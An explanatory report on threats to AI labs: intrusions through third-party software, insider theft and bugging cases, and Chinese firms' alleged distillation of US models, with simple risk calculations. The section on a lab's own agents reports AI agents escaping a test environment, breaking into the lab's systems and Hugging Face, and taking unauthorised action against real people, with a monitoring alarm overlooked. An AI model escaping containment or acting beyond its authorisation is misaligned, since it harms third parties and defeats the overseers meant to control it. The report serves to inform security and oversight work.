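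The two companies also disagree about the damage. Anthropic says that Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, along with contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners, but no source code or model weights. It says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of overstating the danger to national security and of breaking the reward programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum.

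Cathedral has a commercial interest in raising alarm, since it sells cyber security services to the US government. But Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed its findings and called them serious. An unnamed Trump administration official inferred that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. That description undersells the attackers, whose company investors had valued at $1.4 billion.

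In both cases, the intruders entered through another company's software and reached internal discussions or code, which can reveal algorithmic insights. They are not known to have reached model weights. This fits the earlier point that insights are harder to protect than weights.

### A lab's own agents as attackers

The decision model assumes that attackers are outsiders with something to gain. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alarm about the agents on 27 June, but that the staff on duty chose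 not to stop the test.

The agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems on their way out. Such an attacker pays nothing for computing power and is not deterred by the threat of prosecution. It starts inside the lab's network, where most defences against outsiders do not apply. It also grows more capable whenever the lab's models do, whether or not anyone outside wants to steal them. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

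### What defenders do with the same models

A month after the incident, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that it showed the company had underestimated its models' real-world hacking ability. He said OpenAI also uses those models to protect itself. They check code changes for flaws and assess almost all security alerts before any person sees them. They also constantly search for routes an intruder could take through OpenAI's systems, such as accounts with more access than they need, so that staff can close them. People still make the most consequential decisions.

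Sorting alerts matters because large companies receive far more of them than people can examine, and an intruder benefits from every hour an alert waits. But staff can still misjudge an alert once they examine it, as happened with the June alarm at OpenAI, when the tool detected the activity and staff looked at it but misjudged what it meant.

The largest published figure for AI-assisted repair comes from Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He described this as typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. Anthropic is also using Claude to help write its own replacements for outside software, since Cathedral got in through a product of that kind. The work was part of a wider security effort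 for which the company had delayed training its next model.

Anthropic's figure of 18,000 issues is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were or how many remain. Brockman asked a public OpenAI model to check his personal website, and in 15 minutes it listed 13 problems, many of which he thought an attacker probably could not exploit on their own. The model then fixed them in about an hour. If Anthropic's issues are similar, most would have been minor. Fixing them would still help, because attackers often combine small weaknesses into a serious one. Few companies had the staff to fix minor faults when people had to do all the work.

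### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Brockman argues that defenders have a temporary advantage, which he calls a window. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI began giving its strongest hacking abilities only to defenders it trusts, who can find and repair old flaws before attackers get similar models. He also expects AI to help defenders in the longer run by writing more secure code and proving mathematically that a program has no flaws of a given kind. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also rejects the idea that AI will make computer security impossible. He wants developers to verify whole programs, and to do it quickly.

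In his Black Hat talk, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, was less confident. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he said that the industry still needs to achieve improvements that help defence more than attack, and that otherwise "every increase in intelligence favors the attacker".

The old argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one flaw, while defenders have to fix them all. Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws, the defender fixes 90% of them, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one that remains. If the finds are independent, the attacker still has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. If the defender fixes 99%, only one flaw remains and the attacker's chance falls to 10%. On these assumptions, most of the reduction in risk comes from fixing the last 10% of flaws.

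But the flaws that attackers and defenders find are unlikely to be independent when both use similar models. If an attacker can find a flaw with Claude, the defender could probably have found it with Claude first. Defenders who search their own systems with the best available model can remove the flaws that attackers with the same model or a weaker one are most likely to find. This is the strongest reason to believe in Brockman's window. The reason is weaker if attackers use far more computing power on a target than its owner did, because AISI's results show that models find more flaws when they can run for longer.

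The length of the window depends on how soon attackers get models as good as the defenders'. In its study of open-weight models, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated networks. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. If a defender has the best model from the start, takes F months to find and repair the flaws in its systems, and attackers catch up after L months, it is exposed for F − L months. At the current lag, a company that needs a year for repairs is exposed for five to eight months, while one that needs a month is not exposed to attackers who rely on open models.

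Speed of repair therefore matters as much as skill at finding flaws. OpenAI's April 2026 paper lists obstacles to repair, including uneven patching and old systems that no longer receive updates. Many small hospitals, schools and water utilities cannot run the strongest cyber models themselves, so OpenAI plans to reach them through security companies and other intermediaries. For these organisations, F could be years. Labs should be much quicker because they are young companies with skilled engineers.

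Giving defenders the best models first is hard because attackers and defenders can make the same requests. While Hugging Face was dealing with OpenAI's agents, it turned to a leading lab's model for help, but the model's restrictions on hacking got in the way, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Its staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Restrictions can also fail to keep unauthorised users out. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations, but a contractor's employee used their access to Anthropic's services to reach it without permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Any such leak cuts L to zero for those who gain access through it.

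Even a lab with excellent models may not use them to find weaknesses in its own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Less than two weeks later, three researchers entered OpenAI through its community forum, which was running an outdated component. Pedhapati's explanation is that every company depends on suppliers who have suppliers of their own, so an attacker can always go "one step down" from the code that the company checks.

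## Spies, insiders and stolen research

Hacktron and Cathedral both entered through software made by another company. Other intruders have tricked a lab's employees or been employees themselves. A jury has decided one of the main cases, and another awaits trial. Public accounts of the rest come only from the companies and unnamed sources.

### Stolen messages in 2023 and phishing in 2024

Early in 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about GPT-4, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. OpenAI told its staff that April but made no public announcement. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024. Its sources said executives did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no foreign government ties. Nobody outside the company has been able to verify this.

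OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels that every employee could read. But those channels contained details of its newest model, so an intruder could learn something useful without special access.

In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter, a hacking group it suspects is based in China, had sent its employees emails with malware attached, posing as ChatGPT users who needed help. OpenAI said its defences blocked the emails before they reached company inboxes. It also found that the group had been using ChatGPT for research and programming, and closed the accounts. Outsiders are unlikely to learn of failed attempts like this one unless the company discloses them.

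### The Google engineer

The clearest case of an insider stealing AI research is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Federal agents arrested him in March 2024. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, a grand jury charged him with four counts of stealing trade secrets while secretly working for two technology companies based in China. The Justice Department (2025) later announced a broader indictment that added charges of economic espionage. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

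He took thousands of pages describing the chips in Google's data centres and the software that joins thousands of those chips into one machine for training large models. This material is, or is close to, what RAND's 2026 report calls algorithmic insights, and it would be most useful to a company building its own data centres.

Prosecutors said that Ding began copying files to a personal account in May 2022. Google discovered the full extent of the copying in December 2023, more than a year and a half later, after it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Google's own monitoring was only part of the reason it found out.

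### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at the company as an engineer since July 2025. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications (Justice Department, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty and faces up to five years in prison. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

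The room had no security camera when someone planted the device. Cameras elsewhere filmed Alfozan close to the room almost a dozen times in September, according to an Associated Press story in The Times of Israel, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). He was not authorized to use the room. OpenAI then installed a camera there, which filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that security staff found a similar recorder the same day in a bag he had left unattended. Investigators also found that someone had used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build, hide and remotely listen to such a device. OpenAI says its own models helped identify who planted the recorder.

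In a filing on 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), a Bloomberg story, he had sorted the files by date, kept AI-written transcripts of some, and apparently uploaded at least some recordings to an online storage service. His phone held a photograph of a confidential document setting out terms for a partnership between OpenAI and another company. The recordings came to more than 160 hours, and at least one captured a meeting with representatives of a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays Financial Times reporting.

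OpenAI found the device quickly, about two days after someone installed it. But if the recordings cover all of September, most of them predate the installation, and the eavesdropping went on for weeks before anyone noticed.

OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not cover conversations in the room, where executives discussed research, product plans and dealings with governments. RAND's workshop had already warned that an important idea could be small enough to leak through one overheard conversation.

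### What prosecutors do and do not say about Saudi Arabia

Officials presented the arrest as a national security matter from the start. In the Justice Department's announcement, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked it to the "global super intelligence race", and the local US attorney spoke of people who "seek to steal our technology". But the charge does not require proof that a foreign power was involved or that a secret was stolen. According to IANS's *OpenAI engineer held in US over secret recorder*, the complaint does not establish that the Saudi government directed or took part in the recording. The authorities have also not publicly established that any recording reached a foreign government.

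Prosecutors described the Saudi connections in later filings, arguing that Alfozan would flee if the court released him. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly urged him over WhatsApp to come home and join a new AI venture. He agreed but said he would wait until his shares vested. Agents arrested him three days before he was due to fly one way to Riyadh with his family. His wife and baby son left the next day, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought.

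Prosecutors say Alfozan also repeatedly used Codex, an OpenAI tool, to ask about the company's meetings with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and with the Saudi communications ministry. In August and September he was in contact with ministry officials, including the minister. Someone negotiating with OpenAI would learn more from recordings of its executives than from most of its code.

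Alfozan's contacts may have an innocent explanation, though it does not cover the recorder. He had spoken of hoping to return to work in the Saudi technology industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026), and a job change would explain the calls with officials and the flight home. His lawyers say he has no covert ties to the Saudi government and gave investigators access to his phone. They describe him as an over-curious tinkerer.

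Prosecutors have changed their position. In mid-November they said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, an AFP story in The Times of Israel. The following week they said he had probably captured trade secrets, and one of them told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse still released him on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

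According to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026), the government asked the court on 25 November to send Alfozan back to jail. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. When Tse first refused bail in October, he cited a Saudi government offer to pay a "possibly limitless" share of it. The offer shows that the Saudi government wanted Alfozan free, but a government may want that for any citizen in trouble abroad. The public evidence that Alfozan made recordings is strong, if prosecutors have described it accurately, but the evidence that anyone asked him to make them is weak.

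### Applicants with false names

Before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, that it had been the target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. It added that state-backed actors and competitors might put pressure on employees after they join (quoted in Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

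Companies list many possible dangers in a prospectus because omitting one risks a lawsuit, but Anthropic wrote that this one had already happened. The applicants' aims are less clear. US prosecutors have brought several cases over North Koreans who took remote jobs at American companies under false names, and in many of them the main aim was to earn wages for the North Korean government. Such an applicant, if hired, would be a danger to Anthropic even if he knew nothing about model weights, because he would have an employee's access and answer to a government.

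Constantin also summarises a Financial Times report of 24 November, which found that hostile states now target the biggest technology companies. Its examples include a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, a data-analysis company. The head of Strider, which sells companies intelligence about such threats and so has a business interest in them, said that states target these companies "in the same way" as they target countries. But the labs are acting on the same assumption, with OpenAI hiring from the CIA and Anthropic recruiting former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees.

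Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device* reports that an AI researcher turned whistleblower suggested, without offering evidence, that Chinese spies had infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic. The claim may be true, since a good spy leaves little evidence, but that reasoning applies equally to any company.

### Why people are the weak point

In the decision model, an attacker goes ahead when p × V is greater than c + d. For an insider, the cost of the operation (c) is almost nothing and the chance of success (p) is high, because the employee already has a badge and a password. That leaves the expected penalty (d) as the main deterrent. Alfozan earned $385,000 a year and had received $2.2 million in shares when he joined, and an employee caught stealing can lose pay of that kind and go to prison. The deterrent weakens once the shares have vested and the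 employee plans to leave anyway, so the risk is greatest in the last months of a job. The penalty may not deter someone at all if a government is threatening relatives who live under its rule.

People can carry an insight out of a lab in their heads, which they can't do with model weights. Software won't detect this, and they may mean no harm. The risk of a leak therefore depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each of N people who can read it has an independent chance q of leaking it in a given year, through malice or carelessness. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, the same formula as for repeated attacks. If q is 0.1%, a figure invented for illustration, a secret that 50 people can read has about a 5% chance of leaking within a year. With 2,000 readers, the chance is about 86%. Better vetting that halved q would lower the second figure only to about 63%,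 a much smaller reduction than limiting the secret to 50 readers would achieve.

OpenAI long did the opposite, according to five people familiar with its practices who spoke to Reuters. Its shared code repository exposed unrelated projects to anyone with access, and the company kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, a code-hosting service. Some staff raised concerns with senior leaders and the board, and some of them came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

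OpenAI disputes the conclusion more than the details. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protecting itself against insiders, criminals and states. OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive work, and one of Reuters' sources agreed. Another source said that in August 2026 the executive in charge of a new security effort moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto it. These changes suggest that the former employees were broadly right about past security, but their accounts may be out of date because they cannot see what the company fixed after they left.

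The openness of AI labs was partly deliberate. The field grew out of universities, where researchers discuss unfinished work, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept some of that culture because it attracts good people and helps them have ideas. Engineers who can read about a colleague's failed experiment do not have to repeat it. Labs also cannot easily hire only from their own countries. MacroPolo, an American think tank, used papers accepted at a major 2022 conference to study where leading AI researchers were educated. Among those working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.

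### Who gains from the theft

Commentators tend to describe all these cases as espionage, but American law separates them by what the prosecution has to prove.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term per count | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting oral communications | The defendant deliberately captured, or tried to capture, a private conversation without consent | 5 years | Alfozan (charged) |
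| Theft of trade secrets | The defendant took a secret to benefit someone other than its owner, knowing or intending that this would harm the owner | 10 years | Ding (convicted) |
| Economic espionage | The defendant took a secret, knowing or intending that this would benefit a foreign government or its agents | 15 years | Ding (convicted) |
| Acting as a foreign agent | The defendant acted under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the attorney general | 10 years | Former Twitter employee (convicted) |

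Only the foreign-agent offence requires proof that a government gave the orders. The verdict against Ding therefore means that he knew or intended that China would benefit, but he may have acted on his own initiative. He also stood to gain through his start-up, and the two Chinese companies he worked for would have gained as Google's competitors. He was something of a spy, a thief and a poached employee, so choosing one label is not very useful.

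Prosecutors proved state direction in the Twitter case. A jury convicted a former manager of taking bribes to pass user information to Saudi Arabia and its royal family, according to the Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent*. Because the Saudi government had paid an insider at a Silicon Valley company before, investigators looked hard at Alfozan's contacts. The earlier case is not evidence against him.

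Stolen data sent to another country is not proof that its government recruited the thief, since people also move files to countries where they have family or hope to work. According to the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, a grand jury has charged three engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies and moving confidential data to unauthorised locations, including Iran. The case has not yet established whether the engineers took the data or, if they did, why.

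Competitors can get insights legally by hiring the people who have them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI over former xAI employees. In June 2026 a judge dismissed the case for good because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information, according to Law360, a legal news service. An engineer who changes jobs can't legally take files to the new employer, but will still remember which experiments failed. Much of a lab's know-how probably leaves legally this way, and rivals will pay more for it as models become more valuable. The Saudi royal's offer to Alfozan was also a job offer, from a country that wants an AI industry and has the money to recruit people for it.

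### When suspicion falls on a nationality

The Justice Department identified Alfozan as a "Saudi National" and Ding as a "Chinese National" in the headlines announcing their arrests. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, described the recorder as an "alleged attempt by a Saudi national" to steal from OpenAI. But Alfozan had been a permanent US resident since 2020 and had applied for citizenship. He was also OpenAI's only Saudi employee, so his case is a poor basis for conclusions about Saudis.

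Nationality matters to security because a government has more power over its own citizens than over other people, particularly if their parents still live there. The Anthropic prospectus refers to this sort of pressure. But even when people from one country pose a higher risk, very few of them are spies. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, 1,000 of whom come from a country that spies on it, and that one in 1,000 of this group works for a foreign state, compared with one in 10,000 of the other employees. These invented figures make the first group ten times as risky. Treating the whole group as suspects would still burden 999 innocent people for every spy, and would miss nearly 30% of the expected spies, who would be among the other 4,000 employees.

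Evidence on the harm to research comes mainly from universities. Between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to charges against academics, several of whom had only failed to disclose foreign ties. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer, and those who think about leaving may not leave. But the effect also appears in scientists' output. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia et al., 2022) studied life scientists after the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began investigating foreign ties in 2018. Those who had worked with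 colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries.

Company vetting is less harsh than a federal investigation, so a lab might lose fewer researchers. But the lab also depends more heavily on the people it would be vetting, since more than a third of the leading researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China. OpenAI apparently saw the danger of singling out Chinese researchers early, if Aschenbrenner is right that it called his worries about Chinese espionage racist. However, a lab that dismisses the threat of espionage because some people describe it in terms of nationality leaves itself unprotected.

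A lab can avoid much of this conflict by giving each person only the access their work requires, whatever their nationality. Reducing the number of people who know a secret can also protect it better than trying to guess which of them will betray it. Suspicion based on nationality also weakens security, because an employee approached by a foreign official is often the only person who can warn the lab, and has good reason to say nothing if they expect to become a suspect.

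## Copying a model through its public interface

Labs sell answers from most of their models to anyone who pays, so a company can copy a rival model's abilities without breaking in or recruiting an insider. It can buy answers in bulk and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government between them accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale without permission.

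### How distillation works

The copier starts with questions that exercise the skills it wants, such as programming or legal analysis. It sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher, usually through the interface that the lab provides for other companies' software. It discards the poor answers and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. With n questions q₁ to qₙ and the teacher's answers a₁ to aₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

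−(1/n) × [log P(a₁ | q₁) + … + log P(aₙ | qₙ)]

Here P(a | q) is the probability that the student gives answer a to question q. The quantity shrinks as the student becomes more likely to give the teacher's answers.

Copying can involve only a few thousand of a model's answers. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, from November 2026, reviews more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated these to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, then used them to further train a model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is being able to use one expensive query repeatedly. The model being copied can also write practice tasks for the new model or grade its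 attempts.

The student learns only from the teacher's answers, so a skill that no question touches isn't trained directly, though the student may generalise from related examples. The copier doesn't get the teacher's weights, design or training recipe, and it doesn't get the lab's safeguards unless it trains them in. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, describes training on a teacher's answers as the start of a long process that also involves generating and filtering much more data and doing a lot of reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore saves a company some of the research and computing power behind a strong model, but far from all of it.

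### What the accusers report

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China. The memo said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been developing ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. It also accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs (Bloomberg, 2026). The parts of the memo that the two agencies quote concern DeepSeek's methods. Anthropic published figures eleven days later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three companies of such attacks. In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators, according to Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

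| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Date of accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Part of about 24,000 | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | June 2026 |

Every figure in the table comes from Anthropic, which competes with these companies. It says it traced the campaigns through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms. The counts could be too low because they leave out any copying that Anthropic missed, or too high because resellers, according to Anthropic, mix copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so people there who simply want to use it also buy access from resellers. A House committee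 report, summarised in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, found that listings for resold Claude access on the shopping site Taobao had 50,000 transactions.

Alibaba's alleged campaign ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June, and produced more exchanges than the three earlier campaigns combined. This may not mean that such campaigns are growing rapidly, because Anthropic gave no start or end dates for the earlier ones and had spent months improving its detection by June.

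On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also accused mainly Chinese groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo to federal agencies. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory that named the four companies Anthropic had named and two more, StepFun and Z.AI, and dated the activity to at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies counted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and that they consider distillation the core of the companies' AI strategy.

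According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory lists which American models each company copied. DeepSeek has the longest entry. The agencies say its copying helped train its R1 and V3 models, and that the well-known $5.6 million figure for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of this data. DeepSeek's entry includes GPT-5, which came out months after R1, so some of the copying can only have helped later models.

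The advisory is only partly independent of the labs. It cites industry reports about networks of fake accounts and repeats a detail from Anthropic's February post, that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The Reuters review is better evidence that the practice is common, because its sources are Chinese researchers and companies describing their own work. The review doesn't confirm the fake accounts or the millions of exchanges.

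### How good the copies are

In the April memo, Kratsios wrote that the copies appear to perform comparably on "select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged they do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* quotes him calling distillation a "fragile" foundation that will become less reliable as labs get better at detecting it.

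Three months later Kratsios accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models in the world. Moonshot had released K3 on 16 July 2026, claiming that it came close to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 because there was too little time between the two models. Anthropic had also disabled access to Fable worldwide in June, after the Commerce Department restricted it. The accusation could still be partly true if Moonshot copied some answers from Fable but gained little from them. Moonshot admitted to a "noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the best American models, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi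 K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

The people Reuters interviewed in November disagreed in the same way about Chinese models in general. A US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The public evidence does not settle this, because it shows how many answers companies collected but not how much worse their models would have been without those answers.

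### Telling a copier from a customer

Anthropic's post includes an example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Thousands of honest businesses could send the same request. Anthropic became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Spreading requests across accounts hides most of that pattern. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges come to about 640,000 a day, but only about 26 a day for each of the 25,000 accounts. An office worker could send that many. A project as small as the one in Shanghai, which kept about 5,000 answers, might never stand out. Even if a lab knew everything about the traffic, it wouldn't know what the customer does with the answers.

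The September advisory recommends that labs look for unusual patterns, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that ordinary customers who are wrongly suspected get worse answers and have no way to know. Suppose a lab has a million accounts, 25,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 copiers and 9,750 honest customers, so about three in ten of the accounts getting worse answers would belong to honest customers. These figures are invented, but any detector has this problem when honest customers far outnumber copiers.

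### China's reply and the unsettled law

Chinese officials reject the charge. The embassy in Washington called the April memo's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. Its spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. Deutsche Welle reported that after Washington threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, the Commerce Ministry said the accusations lacked a factual basis and applied a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry denied that Chinese companies engaged in the practice but also called it widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET.

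Part of this defence is sound. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and the US agencies accept that the technique is legitimate. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open models. But the Chinese companies had published those models for others to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their output without permission. The American complaint is therefore strongest on fake accounts and broken terms. The claim that learning from another model's answers is theft is weaker, and American labs are badly placed to make it while artists, authors and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work.

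Breaking a company's terms is not in itself a crime, and Reuters says distillation is not illegal. Export controls do not obviously apply either. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Kevin Wolf, a former senior US export-control official, as saying that querying a model over the internet "is not exporting the model". A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend the controls to some uses of American technology through the cloud, but in June it was still in committee. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation that "crosses the line into IP theft", without defining that line. Chinese officials told their American counterparts that month that they were open to acting in cases of theft, but made no commitments. Some Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator what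 counts as ordinary use of foreign models.

### Whether copiers are the adversaries OpenAI expected

Distillation provides the clearest public evidence for two parts of OpenAI's forecast, the number of attackers and their persistence. Six companies have been accused of it by name, more than for any other kind of attack on the labs. Several of them also seem persistent. If the accusations are accurate, Moonshot kept copying after Anthropic publicly named it in February, and MiniMax was ready to switch to a new model within a day. When Anthropic closed a reseller's accounts, new ones took their place.

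But these companies want useful abilities at a low price, so they are a different kind of adversary from an intelligence service. The advisory says the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld points out that the advisory offers no direct evidence of state direction. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation, largely to spread AI through industry, but do not tell companies to distil American models.

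The approach of AGI is also only one reason for companies to copy more. American chip controls, which the US government tightened again in November 2026, limit the computing power available to Chinese labs and so make answers from existing models more valuable to them. Anthropic refuses to sell in China, so even ordinary customers there are breaking its rules. Copying would probably have grown even if the best models had stopped improving, though copiers prefer the newest models, which suggests that better ones do attract them.

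### Whether copying replaces theft

Under the decision model, a company would sometimes copy an AI model that it wouldn't steal. In the earlier example, theft would bring the competitor firm an expected $4 million against $10 million in costs and penalties. Suppose copying reliably gives the firm $20 million, a tenth of the AI model's value. A campaign the size of Alibaba's, at 1,000 tokens per exchange, would use about 29 billion tokens. At RAND's 2024 estimate of running costs, those tokens would cost less than $150,000, and even at twenty times that price they would cost less than $3 million. The penalty may be no worse than losing some accounts. The firm would therefore do better by copying the AI model than by stealing it.

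For a state the calculation is different. If copying already provides a fraction f of the model's value, stealing the weights adds only the remainder, so theft is worth attempting when

p × (1 − f) × V > c + d

The state in the example has a 5% chance of stealing a prize worth $2 billion, at a cost of $10 million. It would give up on theft only if copying provided more than 90% of the value. Copying is unlikely to provide that much, because a state may want hacking abilities that the lab doesn't sell, unreleased models, or discoveries the lab has kept secret, and it can't get these by querying a public model.

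The record is consistent with this division but can't prove it. SecureWorld's account of the advisory describes extensive copying of answers but no theft of weights, and no one has publicly confirmed a theft of weights by anyone else. If copying does satisfy most companies, the number of copiers is weak evidence of how many adversaries would try to steal weights. It does show that many companies would value the weights if they could get them cheaply and without much risk.

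### Keeping the best models off the market

A lab could stop copiers from reaching its strongest model by not selling it. Anthropic nearly did this in April 2026, when it limited Mythos to about 40 organisations. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5 to paying customers on 23 April and claimed that it had many of the abilities of Anthropic's latest model. By the middle of the year, according to the advisory, Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. Withholding a model does little to stop copying if a competitor sells a similar one, and the lab loses revenue it could have spent on research or security.

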